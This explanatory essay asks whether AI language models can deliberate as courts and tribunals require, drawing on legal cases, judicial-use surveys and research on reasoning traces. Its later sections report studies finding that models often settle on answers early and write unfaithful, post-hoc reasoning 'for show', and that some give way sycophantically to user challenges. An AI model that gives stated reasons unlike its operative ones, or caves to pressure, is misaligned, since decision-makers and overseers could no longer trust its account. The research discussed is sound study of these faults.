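# What Institutions Mean by Genuine Deliberation, and Whether AI Systems Can Meet It

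## What deliberation means and how a language model reaches an answer

Deliberation means weighing considerations for and against open alternatives and deciding on that basis. Courts, arbitral tribunals, professional boards and ethics committees owe it to the people whose cases come before them, and a decision reached without it may be overturned on appeal. Until recently, the decision-maker was always a person or a group of people. Judges and tribunals have now begun to use language models, AI systems that produce text by repeatedly computing probabilities for possible next pieces of text and selecting one of those pieces. Some lawyers and philosophers hold that such a machine cannot deliberate at all, while others think it depends on what the machine does with a case.

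Suppose a nursing board must decide whether to revoke a nurse's licence. The file holds a conviction for stealing painkillers from a hospital ward, a report from a rehabilitation programme, and letters from patients who want the nurse to keep working. The conviction counts in favour of revocation. The report counts against it, if the board believes the report. The letters also count against it, though perhaps only a little, since patients rarely know what was stolen. Under the definition, the board deliberates if both outcomes are still possible when it opens the file, it works out how much each document matters, and it bases its vote on that assessment.

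Activities other than deliberation can end in the same vote. A clerk who knows that the board revoked the licence in nine of its last ten theft cases can predict revocation with some confidence without opening the rehabilitation report. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a class of court software that works in much the same way. This predictive AI sorts data from past cases, finds patterns in what judges did and uses them to make forecasts.

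Calculation also differs from deliberation. Suppose the board's rulebook gave five points for a theft conviction, subtracted two for a completed rehabilitation programme, and required revocation at three. The clerk could settle the case by doing the sum. Nobody would have deliberated about this particular nurse, although whoever wrote the rulebook may have deliberated about nurses in general.

Giving reasons after the fact is the hardest of these to spot. Suppose the chair sees the word "theft", settles on revocation, and afterwards writes three careful pages about the report and the letters. The chair's stated reasons then differ from the operative reasons, which are the considerations that produced the decision. Yet a board that had weighed everything might have written the same three pages, word for word.

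People often do all of these things. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a Brazilian federal judge, describe judges who spend hours on pleadings that run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few features, then write almost identical judgments. A comparison with AI should therefore not assume that people always deliberate.

### Why institutions demand deliberation

The plainest reason is accuracy. A board that reads the report may learn that the nurse stole to feed an addiction and has since overcome it. If the board hears from the hospital, it may also learn that the report is out of date. Lawyers call the duty to hear both sides *audi alteram partem*. The legal scholar Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that hearing the parties is not enough if nothing they say could persuade the decision-maker. But accuracy alone is a weak reason, because it would favour a forecasting tool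 over the board if the tool made fewer mistakes about which nurses would steal again.

Fairness to the person affected depends less on the error rate. The nurse could lose a livelihood and has an interest in having someone consider and answer the nurse's arguments, even if the answer is no. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, attributes this view to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, for whom due process means that one person hears another and must respond in good faith. Pasquale accepts that automation may reduce errors but warns that it may also reduce public trust.

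Avery treats legitimacy as a matter of perception and says that people who see the law as fair tend to trust it, comply with it and cooperate with officials. Avery contrasts law with surgery and share trading, where most of us accept a good result whoever or whatever produced it. Some theorists go further and hold that law is essentially deliberative. The narrower claim about public trust can be tested, and the evidence is mixed. Ferrari and colleagues cite an experiment by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh in which Black participants rated the legitimacy of courts that used AI notably higher than White and Hispanic participants did, perhaps because they saw AI as a check on biased judges.

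Several bodies police the demand. The nurse could seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the board made its decision lawfully, not whether it made the best one. Appeal courts supervise lower courts. Courts can also annul arbitral awards, and Suttle reports that the courts in Quebec recently annulled one that appeared to be substantially AI-drafted. Judicial councils issue guidance in advance, and Ireland's cautions judges against relying on AI tools for legal analysis. These reviewers don't see the decision being made and work mostly from the file and the stated reasons, so they are poorly placed to tell whether the decision-maker weighed the arguments or rationalised a conclusion.

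### How a language model produces an answer

Suppose the board's clerk gives a language model the whole file and asks whether the board should revoke the licence. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numerical settings fixed by training. Suttle puts the number of parameters in the hundreds of billions. The model uses the tokens in the file and the question to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A higher score means that a token is more likely to come next.

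A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score zᵢ, and T is a setting that engineers call the temperature, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end of the answer.

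Suppose the answer so far reads "The board should", and only three continuations have any real chance: "revoke" with a score of 2, "suspend" with 1 and "retain" with 0. At a temperature of 1, "revoke" has a probability of about 67%. At 0.5 it rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. At a temperature close to zero, the program takes the top-scoring token almost every time. At ordinary settings, the same file can therefore produce revocation in one run and retention in another, even though only the random draw differs.

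But the draw is only the last step. The model computes the scores from the entire file, and changing a line in the rehabilitation report can alter them. People disagree about whether anything in that computation amounts to weighing. Calling it "probabilistic" does not settle the disagreement, since the word has several senses.

Training sets the model's parameters. In the first and longest stage, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. After this stage, the model can plausibly continue a half-written judgment. Further training on sample answers and human ratings makes it answer questions instead of just continuing them.

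A reasoning model is a language model with additional training to write out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Given the nurse's file, the model might list the conviction, quote the report, make a case for revocation and then abandon that case because the thefts stopped after treatment. It produces both the trace and the answer through the same token-by-token loop. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so what the model writes in the trace can change the answer.

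Developers teach this habit largely through reward. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, often in mathematics or programming. A checking program rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make similar text more probable. Over many rounds, the model learns to check its steps and go back when an approach fails, because attempts that do so succeed more often.

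The reward usually depends on the final answer, so this kind of training favours traces that help to reach a right answer, whether or not they are faithful (reflect what actually produced the answer). Questions like the nurse's also have no answer key, so developers have to rely on ratings by people or other models, and a rater can easily reward an answer that only reads like good judgment.

### Drafting aid, adviser, decider

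How much this matters depends on the job an institution gives the model. A model used as a drafting aid puts into words a decision a person has already reached. Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, described a similar use in 2023. By Avery's account, Birss already knew the answer when he asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, and he put the paragraph it produced into a judgment. A model used as an adviser supplies an assessment before the person decides. The American appeals judge Kevin Newsom has experimented with this in at least two opinions by asking language models what key terms mean.

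When a model acts as a decider, its output becomes the decision, perhaps after a human signs off on it. The American Arbitration Association has launched an arbitration service that comes close to this. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying the concept is "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output.

The nurse's board could use a model in any of these ways: it could vote and have the model write up the result, read the model's recommendation before voting, or have its chair approve whatever order the model produced. In practice, one use can turn into another. Avery gives the example of OLGA and Frauke, software that helps German courts with large numbers of cases by sorting them, pulling out the facts and putting together draft judgments. A draft judgment already contains an outcome and reasons for it, even if the judge has not yet thought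 about the case. If the judge signs it unread, the drafting aid has determined the outcome. The October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* commits the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary in England and Wales to AI that supports judicial decision-making and does not replace it.

The most careful survey of judges' use of AI comes from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied in December 2025. Of those who replied, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Another question suggested lower use, with 51% ticking "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had reported using one of the listed tools.

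Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, 30.0% used AI for legal research, 15.5% to review documents and 4.5% to inform decisions. Two judges (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions and other documents for the case file, and two (1.8%) used it to make decisions.

The figure for informing decisions probably understates the adviser role, because a judge who reads precedents picked out by a research tool has taken a kind of advice, though few would report it that way. The sample is also thin, with only six appeals judges, and some respondents did not know whether their own staff used AI. *Judicial use of generative AI*, a separate project from the National Center for State Courts, draws on interviews with 13 judges in ten states. All of them used generative AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, but they took part as known early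 adopters, so the interviews are weak evidence about judges in general. Some used it to summarise long filings or to draft text. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that by March 2026 federal judges were increasingly trying it for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

Brazil, which has one of the highest litigation rates in the world, adopted the technology early. Justen (2026) cites a 2024 survey by the National Council of Justice (CNJ) in which about half of judges and court staff had already used generative AI. CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists AI projects in operation at 33 courts, or 64.7% of those that responded. Use by judges has since risen sharply, but only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it (Motta, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência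 é lacuna*, December 2026).

Brazilian rules let judges choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, although the court's internal systems must log its use (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). One São Paulo judge, Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, moved to a civil court intending from the start to rely on AI to handle the volume of cases. He says this is not "blind delegation" because he and his staff check everything (Galf, 2026, *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*). A litigant who reads one of these rulings may have no way of knowing whether the model drafted it, advised the judge or decided the case.

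### Seven criteria

Courts and philosophers have developed several criteria for telling a reasoned decision from one that only looks reasoned. Not everyone accepts all of them, and the fifth is the most contested.

- The decision-maker must consider the material in the case, so a board that never opened the rehabilitation report has failed at the start.
- It must keep an open mind until it has weighed the reasons.
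- It must respond to relevant reasons, such as the nurse's recovery, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as the nurse's surname.
- The reasons it states must be the ones that really produced the decision.
- It must have a mind, on the view that only a being that understands reasons can weigh them.
- Where the law gives a decision to a group, the members must deliberate with one another and not merely add up their votes.
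- It must be the right person or body to decide, which limits delegation, the handing of a decision to someone or something other than the person appointed to make it.

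## Considering the material in the case

A decision-maker has to take in what a document says before weighing it. Australian courts have turned this into a legal test of whether the decision-maker gave "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" to the merits of the case. Justice Gummow used the phrase in *Khan*, a 1987 immigration case about applying policy without regard to the individual. Judges also use a phrase from *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), which describes considering something as an "active intellectual process", but neither phrase gives courts a way to find out what a decision-maker was thinking.

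### Forty-three minutes

One way to judge whether a decision-maker considered the material is to check how much time they spent on it. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), two men challenged the immigration minister's decisions to cancel their visas. Mr Taulahi, a Tongan citizen, had lived in Australia for about 25 years, and Mr Carrascalao, who came from East Timor at the age of seven, for 41. Both had long criminal records and past links to outlaw motorcycle gangs. The Minister had already cancelled their visas once, but at 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016 the court set those cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release. To keep them in detention, the Minister had to cancel the visas again that evening.

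Officials emailed the Carrascalao papers to the Minister's office at 7:37 pm and the Taulahi papers at 7:43 pm, about 700 pages in all. At 7:49 a member of the Minister's staff texted, "I should have it sorted in 40 min". The Minister cancelled Taulahi's visa at 8:18 and Carrascalao's at 8:25. The judges allowed five minutes for printing each batch and calculated that the Minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases.

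The judges did not expect the Minister to read 700 pages, and accepted that a minister may use summaries prepared by the department. But at a minimum he had to take in two departmental submissions and two draft statements of reasons, 41 pages in total, and decide whether he needed to look at any of the attachments. The draft reasons stated repeatedly that the Minister had "noted", "considered" or "had regard to" something. The judges treated each of these as a claim about his state of mind, and thought that forming so many states of mind would take considerable time. They also took into account how much was at stake for the two families and that neither man had any right to be heard beforehand, and concluded that 43 minutes was too short.

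Neither the Minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the court more confident in its inference. The Minister had signed a statement that he had given "full consideration to all of the information before me". The judges said he may have believed this, but his belief did not settle the matter. They set aside both decisions and again ordered the men's release.

The reasoning has limits. Carrascalao also argued that the Minister had given only lip service to his solicitor's material, but he lost on that point, partly because the material was short and he had not shown that the department's summary was inaccurate or incomplete. The person challenging the decision has the burden of proof, and few will have a timeline like this one, some of which was disclosed only because the court demanded to know why the men were still in detention. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti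 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), one of the issues was whether the applicant had proved that the Minister took only eleven minutes.

### Read, identify, understand and evaluate

Australia's highest court, the High Court, defined the duty more concretely in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). A man from South Sudan had lost his visa and made representations (written arguments to the decision-maker) that sending him back would breach Australia's international obligations. The majority held that a decision-maker must "read, identify, understand and evaluate" such representations. The decision-maker must take in the facts and arguments and appreciate who is making them, and may then give them whatever weight seems right. Long, clear and relevant representations require more effort than vague ones.

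The majority also warned that older labels, such as those using "genuine" and "realistic", can turn judicial review into merits review, which asks whether the decision was right. Suppose the nursing board reads the patients' letters and gives them almost no weight. The nurse's lawyer could argue that a board that had *genuinely* considered the letters would have given them more. A sympathetic judge might agree, but would then be reweighing the letters.

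Courts can still intervene when a decision-maker overlooks or misunderstands relevant material, or misses a substantial and clearly articulated argument. These errors are easier to check for than genuineness, because a judge can compare the file with the reasons. The ruling did little for the South Sudanese man, however, because, as the Human Rights Law Centre explains, the majority allowed the decision-maker to read his claim and then put off assessing it until he applied for a different visa.

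### When a summary is enough

A decision-maker who must "read" representations can sometimes rely on somebody else's summary, the High Court of Australia held in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen, an American, had lost his visa after drug convictions and asked for it back. His representations and the supporting material came to 213 pages and included a handwritten plea and letters from his partner and children. The Minister read a 13-page departmental submission and a 15-page draft of the reasons for refusing, but none of the 213 pages, and signed the draft.

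Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, adds that the Minister had had the papers for 30 hours and 20 minutes. The Minister reported his decision by sending a photograph of the signed page on somebody's lap, with a steering wheel in view. By making the decision personally instead of leaving it to an official, he also took away McQueen's right to appeal to a tribunal on the merits.

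Two lower courts held that the Minister had to look at the representations himself. The second of them stressed that McQueen was trying to persuade somebody, and that his own handwriting might leave a different impression from a typed summary. All seven High Court judges disagreed. A minister may rely on a summary alone, on several conditions:

- The statute must allow it, since Parliament can require a minister to read particular documents.
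- The summary must be accurate and give a full account of the essential content.
- The material must be suitable for summarising. A photograph may not be, and an argument may lose its force in a shorter version.
- If the department asks the minister to look at a document, the minister must at least consider doing so.

The department's mistakes also count as the minister's. If the summary leaves out a material fact that the minister has to consider, a court can set the decision aside even if the minister read all of the summary.

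Two of the judges, Jagot and Beech-Jones, described the essential content as the "salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter". On their view, a challenger must identify something important that the summary left out, not just a difference in tone or emotional impact. McQueen had not identified any such omission. This rule is workable, but it does not protect everything that persuades people. For example, a plea in a child's handwriting may move a reader in a way that "the applicant's children support his request" does not.

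### Due regard and conscientious consideration

English courts ask similar questions about what reached the decision-maker. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality in their decisions. In *Brown v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), a case on an earlier version of the duty, Lord Justice Aikens said that a public body must perform that duty "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". Ticking boxes is not enough, and the body cannot delegate the duty.

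In *Bracking* (2013), the Court of Appeal considered the government's decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped disabled people live independently. It found a breach because, as Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* explains, nobody had drawn the Minister's attention to the possible harm to disabled people or to her legal duties. Being generally aware of equality issues was not enough, because she had to consider the specific matters listed in the statute. *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013) says officials must be "rigorous in both enquiring and reporting" and not merely tell ministers what they want to hear. A few months later the same court upheld the cut to housing benefit known as the bedroom tax. Legal Action Group's *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* attributes the different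 result to the minister's knowledge of both the risks to disabled people and his legal duties.

Public bodies have a related duty when they run consultations. In its 2014 *Moseley* ruling, the UK Supreme Court endorsed four requirements from an older case, the last being that responses "must be conscientiously taken into account". A consultation can draw tens of thousands of responses, far more than any minister could read. Meeting the duty therefore depends heavily on whoever sorts and summarises them, and in Britain AI increasingly does that work.

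### What reading time can show about a machine

Reading time was useful evidence in *Carrascalao* because people read slowly. If somebody had a long file for only a few minutes, we can be fairly sure they did not take it in. But having a file for longer does not show that somebody read it. The minister in *McQueen* had the papers for more than a day and left most of them unread.

A language model can process a file in seconds, and its speed is almost no evidence of how well it used the contents. A court that applied the 43-minute reasoning to models would fail all of them, even one that picked up every material fact. The court would be just as wrong to assume that a model considered everything because it processed the whole file, since the text may have had very little influence on the answer.

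Better evidence can come from checking whether the document went into the model at all. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and software may cut a file that exceeds the limit. The *Carrascalao* judges discussed an earlier Australian case that was decided on a similar failure, in which the representations had never reached the minister. A log of a model's inputs could settle this question more reliably than a reconstruction of how a minister spent an evening. Another check is to change or remove a document and see whether the output changes. Researchers can also compare a model's summary with the file or with an expert's summary.

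### What model summaries leave out

In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) made this last comparison for 12 language models and 100 American civil-rights cases. The case files were roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens long. Legal experts had already written a summary of each case, which takes one to four hours. The researchers compared the models' summaries with the experts' using a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement.

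The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.3% on recall, which measures how much of the experts' checklist information appeared in its summary. It scored 66.6% on precision, which measures how much of the checklist information in its summary matched the experts'. Like Gemini, most of the models left out information more often than they included wrong information. They did well on filing dates but struggled with settlements and related cases. Gemini's combined score was about 10% lower on the longest files than on the shortest.

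Some of the 45% that the model missed may be minor, because an expert's summary is itself a selection. For the same reason, a true fact that the expert left out counts against the model's precision. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. Still, some of the omissions would matter a good deal in law. For example, a judge who did not know that the parties had settled could misunderstand the whole case.

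When the researchers had models go through the file in chunks and fill in the checklist as they went, recall rose by an average of 28 points over the top models' summaries. The models could evidently find much of what they left out of a single overall summary. But a checklist only covers what its designers thought of, and 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that were not on it. An unusual argument, of the kind a desperate applicant might make, could easily be missing from it too.

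### Sorting the public's answers

The British government's main tool for consultations, Consult, generates a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and a language model assigns each response to one or more themes. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the government team that built the tool, tested it on a consultation about disability benefits. In the main phase, reviewers checked 70,738 responses and left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of them. In a separate phase, two people reviewed each of 17,000 responses and chose the same themes for 65% of them.

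The evaluation also reports an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a reviewer picks two themes and the tool picks only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The average F1 was 0.816 between the tool and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concludes that the tool agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

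That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers saw the tool's themes first and then edited them. If the tool assigns themes A and B to a response, and one reviewer adds C while another adds D, each reviewer's list scores 0.8 against the tool's but only 0.67 against the other reviewer's. The tool scores higher because both reviewers started from its answer. A fairer test would have had reviewers choose themes without seeing the tool's.

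Results varied more for responses from a campaign website. The tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored against each other. In a later round with single reviewers, it scored about 0.86. The evaluation contains no explanation for the increase.

Reviewers added 19,047 theme assignments and removed 6,498, so here too the tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. The errors had little effect on the overall picture, as the common themes moved by an average of half a place in the rankings. The tool did about equally well for disabled and non-disabled respondents. These results are reassuring for a minister who wants to know what most people said.

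Arguments that only a few people made also matter in law. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200, as making a substantive point that none of the listed themes covered. Some may have been trivial, but they may also have included the best objections to the policy. *Consult*, a technical record from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), describes a further step that rewrites some topics in neutral language to remove signs of agreement or disagreement. This makes responses easier to count but can remove part of an argument's force.

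Officials can catch such problems if they read enough of the responses. On the disability consultation the median check took 19 seconds, which is reasonable for answers often only a few dozen words long. The checking in a review of the water industry is more worrying. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. If that is the total working time, it comes to about a second and a half per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. The *Carrascalao* inference can also be drawn about people who check a machine's output. Even so, demand for Consult exceeds capacity, and *Consult* (2026), a sign-up page for government teams, gives 2027 as the date for a full rollout.

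Local planners have had similar experiences with PlanAI, a tool that summarises responses to development plans. The housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026) reports that an early trial cut the analysis from 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes. Five more planning authorities then tried it. The team in Greenwich found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies, and some reports at first failed to distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. The ministry advises officers to treat the output as a first draft. In one area about 5% of respondents opted out of AI summarising, and staff analysed their responses by hand.

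### Could a machine summary satisfy McQueen?

A machine-written text could probably satisfy the wording of *McQueen* in some cases, because accuracy and completeness are properties of a text, and a machine can produce a text that has both. The *Gavel* results suggest that a single overall summary of a very long file is risky, and that a piece-by-piece search followed by a human check would be safer.

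The reason behind the rule is harder to extend to a machine. Courts let ministers rely on summaries because the law treats a department's collective knowledge and experience as the minister's own. Boughey argues that this assumes public servants are expert and impartial, and points to recent Australian inquiries that found some officials too eager to please. A model from an outside company is not part of the department, and courts don't have to treat its output as the department's knowledge. An official could get around this by checking the model's draft against the file and adopting it. The summary, including any mistakes, would then be the department's.

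Checking a summary properly would use up much of the time the model saved. An official can catch an invented fact by looking for it in the file, but has to know what else the file contains to notice that a fact is missing. A quick check will therefore tend to miss omissions, which are the more common kind of error.

All this concerns a person who decides with a machine's help. If the model made the decision itself, reviewers could test whether it had identified the facts and arguments, but it would be harder to establish that it understood them. *Pintarich*, an Australian tax case, also raises the question of whether a decision requires a mental process.

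Suppose a model summarises the nurse's file but leaves out the rehabilitation report, and the board reads the summary carefully before revoking the licence. If a court applied *McQueen* to the board, the nurse would have a strong case, since the report is the main evidence of recovery. But the nurse would have to show that the summary omitted the report, and could do that only by seeing the summary.

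## Keeping an open mind until the reasons are weighed

A decision-maker can read every page of a file and still have decided beforehand. Suppose the chair of the nursing board once told a newspaper that nurses who steal drugs should never work again. The chair now reads the rehabilitation report closely and votes to revoke the licence. Lawyers call this prejudgment if nothing in the report could have changed the vote, but the vote is usually lawful if the chair only leaned towards revocation beforehand.

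### A leaning and a closed mind

The leading Australian case is the High Court's *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Jia* (2001). Jia Legeng, a Chinese citizen, had received a prison sentence of more than six years for offences against a former partner, including rape. A tribunal nevertheless twice found him to be of good character, which qualified him for a visa. In April 1997 the immigration minister said on the radio, "I don't believe you are of good character if you've committed significant criminal offences". He also complained about the tribunal's decision in a letter to its president. In June he cancelled Jia's visa, 18 days after it was granted.

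Jia lost his case. Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Gummow rejected his lawyers' argument that any inclination of mind amounted to bias. They said a decision-maker's mind need not be blank, only "open to persuasion". Prejudgment is a commitment so firm that it is "incapable of alteration, whatever evidence or arguments may be presented". The Minister's letter had called the seriousness of the crime "an important consideration", which implied that he weighed it against others. His department had also briefed him on Jia's side, including the hardship Jia might suffer if he had to leave.

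According to Justice Hayne, to accuse a decision-maker of prejudgment is to claim that they hold an opinion on something at issue and will apply it without considering the facts and arguments of the case afresh. The question must also be one that the law requires them to consider afresh. The nursing board may decide in advance that stealing from a ward is serious misconduct, but not that this nurse has not recovered. Hayne noted that accusations often fail because an opinion, even one stated in public, does not show that its holder will disregard the evidence.

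The law has good reason to tolerate leanings. Specialist tribunals are supposed to build up knowledge from one case to the next, and ministers have to talk about policy in public. A leaning also does limited damage, since it only means that a stronger argument is needed to overcome it. Judges must meet a stricter standard, which is to give a reasonable observer no ground to fear that they have prejudged the case. Justice Kirby would have applied a version of that standard to the Minister and barred him from deciding Jia's case.

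### Policies that leave room for argument

A rule can stop a decision-maker from keeping an open mind just as much as an opinion can. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), a House of Lords case, a gas company had spent over £4 million on metal cylinders costing about £20 each. A statute allowed the government to pay grants towards new industrial equipment, normally at 20% of the cost, so the company stood to receive roughly £800,000. But the ministry had a rule against giving grants for any item that cost less than £25.

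The company argued that a minister with a discretion could not bind himself in this way. Lord Reid thought the minister could, and most of the other judges agreed. An authority that handles many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy, which may be so precise that it amounts to a rule. But whoever exercises the discretion must not "shut his ears to an application", and must be willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". The ministry's officials had considered everything the company said, so the court upheld the rule.

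Viscount Dilhorne found it "somewhat pointless" to make officials consider applications that their policy bound them to refuse, though applicants could still ask for a change of policy. His criticism shows a weakness in the test, because an authority can easily appear to listen when no argument could succeed.

Researchers can test whether a language model's outcome is still open when its reasoning begins, and whether a good argument can change it, because they can rerun the model, stop it partway and change what it reads. Courts cannot rerun the Minister's decision with a better letter from Jia.

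### Is the outcome still open?

One method is to cut a reasoning trace short. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model finish its trace, then fed the trace back cut off after each sentence in turn, forcing an immediate answer each time. With Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the model kept throughout the answer it gave with no reasoning at all. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

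An answer can stay the same without having been prejudged. A judge who forms a view from the case papers and hears nothing at the hearing that changes it has done nothing wrong. To test whether an answer was prejudged, researchers have to supply a reason to change it.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers removed models' reasoning traces or replaced them with wrong ones. Removing the trace changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Wrong traces changed more, including over half of every model's answers on a test of spotting anachronisms. These models mostly did not need the reasoning to reach an answer, yet bad reasoning could still change it. Other models resisted bad reasoning better. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models could still answer correctly after researchers corrupted their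 reasoning, and larger models did so more reliably.

On harder problems the outcome often does start open. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only traces in which reasoning had improved the result. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its current answer after sentence i, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence at which the increase

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

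is largest. The increase was usually abrupt. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached the boundary after only 13–23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before it, models sometimes held one or more other answers with confidence and then dropped them. After it, they often went on hedging and rechecking, with almost no effect on the answer.

The researchers also altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the traces with early errors stopped at the boundary, so the model had no later steps in which to catch the errors.

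Models sometimes commit to an answer late. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once the answer it gives when forced to respond is correct and stays correct. In step-by-step calculations, this happened near the end of the reasoning trace, and models that could answer correctly at the start often became unable to do so partway through. Early commitment does most harm when the answer is wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of its errors.

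### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A model's internal activity can reveal its answer before the answer appears in its text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from this activity. They compared the probes with answers the models were forced to give early and with a second language model that read only the written reasoning.

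On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

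On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text reader improved together. The researchers measured the gap between their rates of improvement, where zero means the text keeps pace with the internal activity. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may still have been for show.

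Real changes of mind occurred on the easier exam too. On a question about the programming language Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched. Backtracking and reconsideration were about twice as frequent in traces where confidence was not high throughout. They did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, however, so a phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" does not prove that the answer was still open.

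Some choices can be detected even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would use a software tool before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's internal activity to push it towards the opposite choice, its behaviour reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning trace often supported the new choice rather than the original one. This is similar to the board chair who decides on seeing the word "theft" and then writes three careful pages of reasons.

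Most of these experiments use questions with a known right answer, so they are weaker evidence about cases like the nurse's, where the model may have less reason to settle on an answer early.

### Can an objection change the answer?

Openness is only useful if the decision-maker can tell a good objection from a bad one. A board that reversed its decision whenever a lawyer objected would be open to persuasion in a sense, but it would not be deliberating. AI models can have a similar fault, a tendency to give way to the user that researchers call sycophancy.

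In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested how often models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones when challenged. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and Lee replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had 96 tokens for its response, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

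Whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

and the challenge helps when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with the longer replies, that threshold is 76%. It started at 66%, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. A model that is nearly always right has more to lose from doubting itself.

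Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B stand firm by altering its internal activity. When answers were taken before any reasoning, the strongest version of the intervention eliminated caving, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, so the model was in effect no longer open to correction. Polite wording was also a poor guide to whether a model would change its answer. OLMo-2, another of the models, opened 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers.

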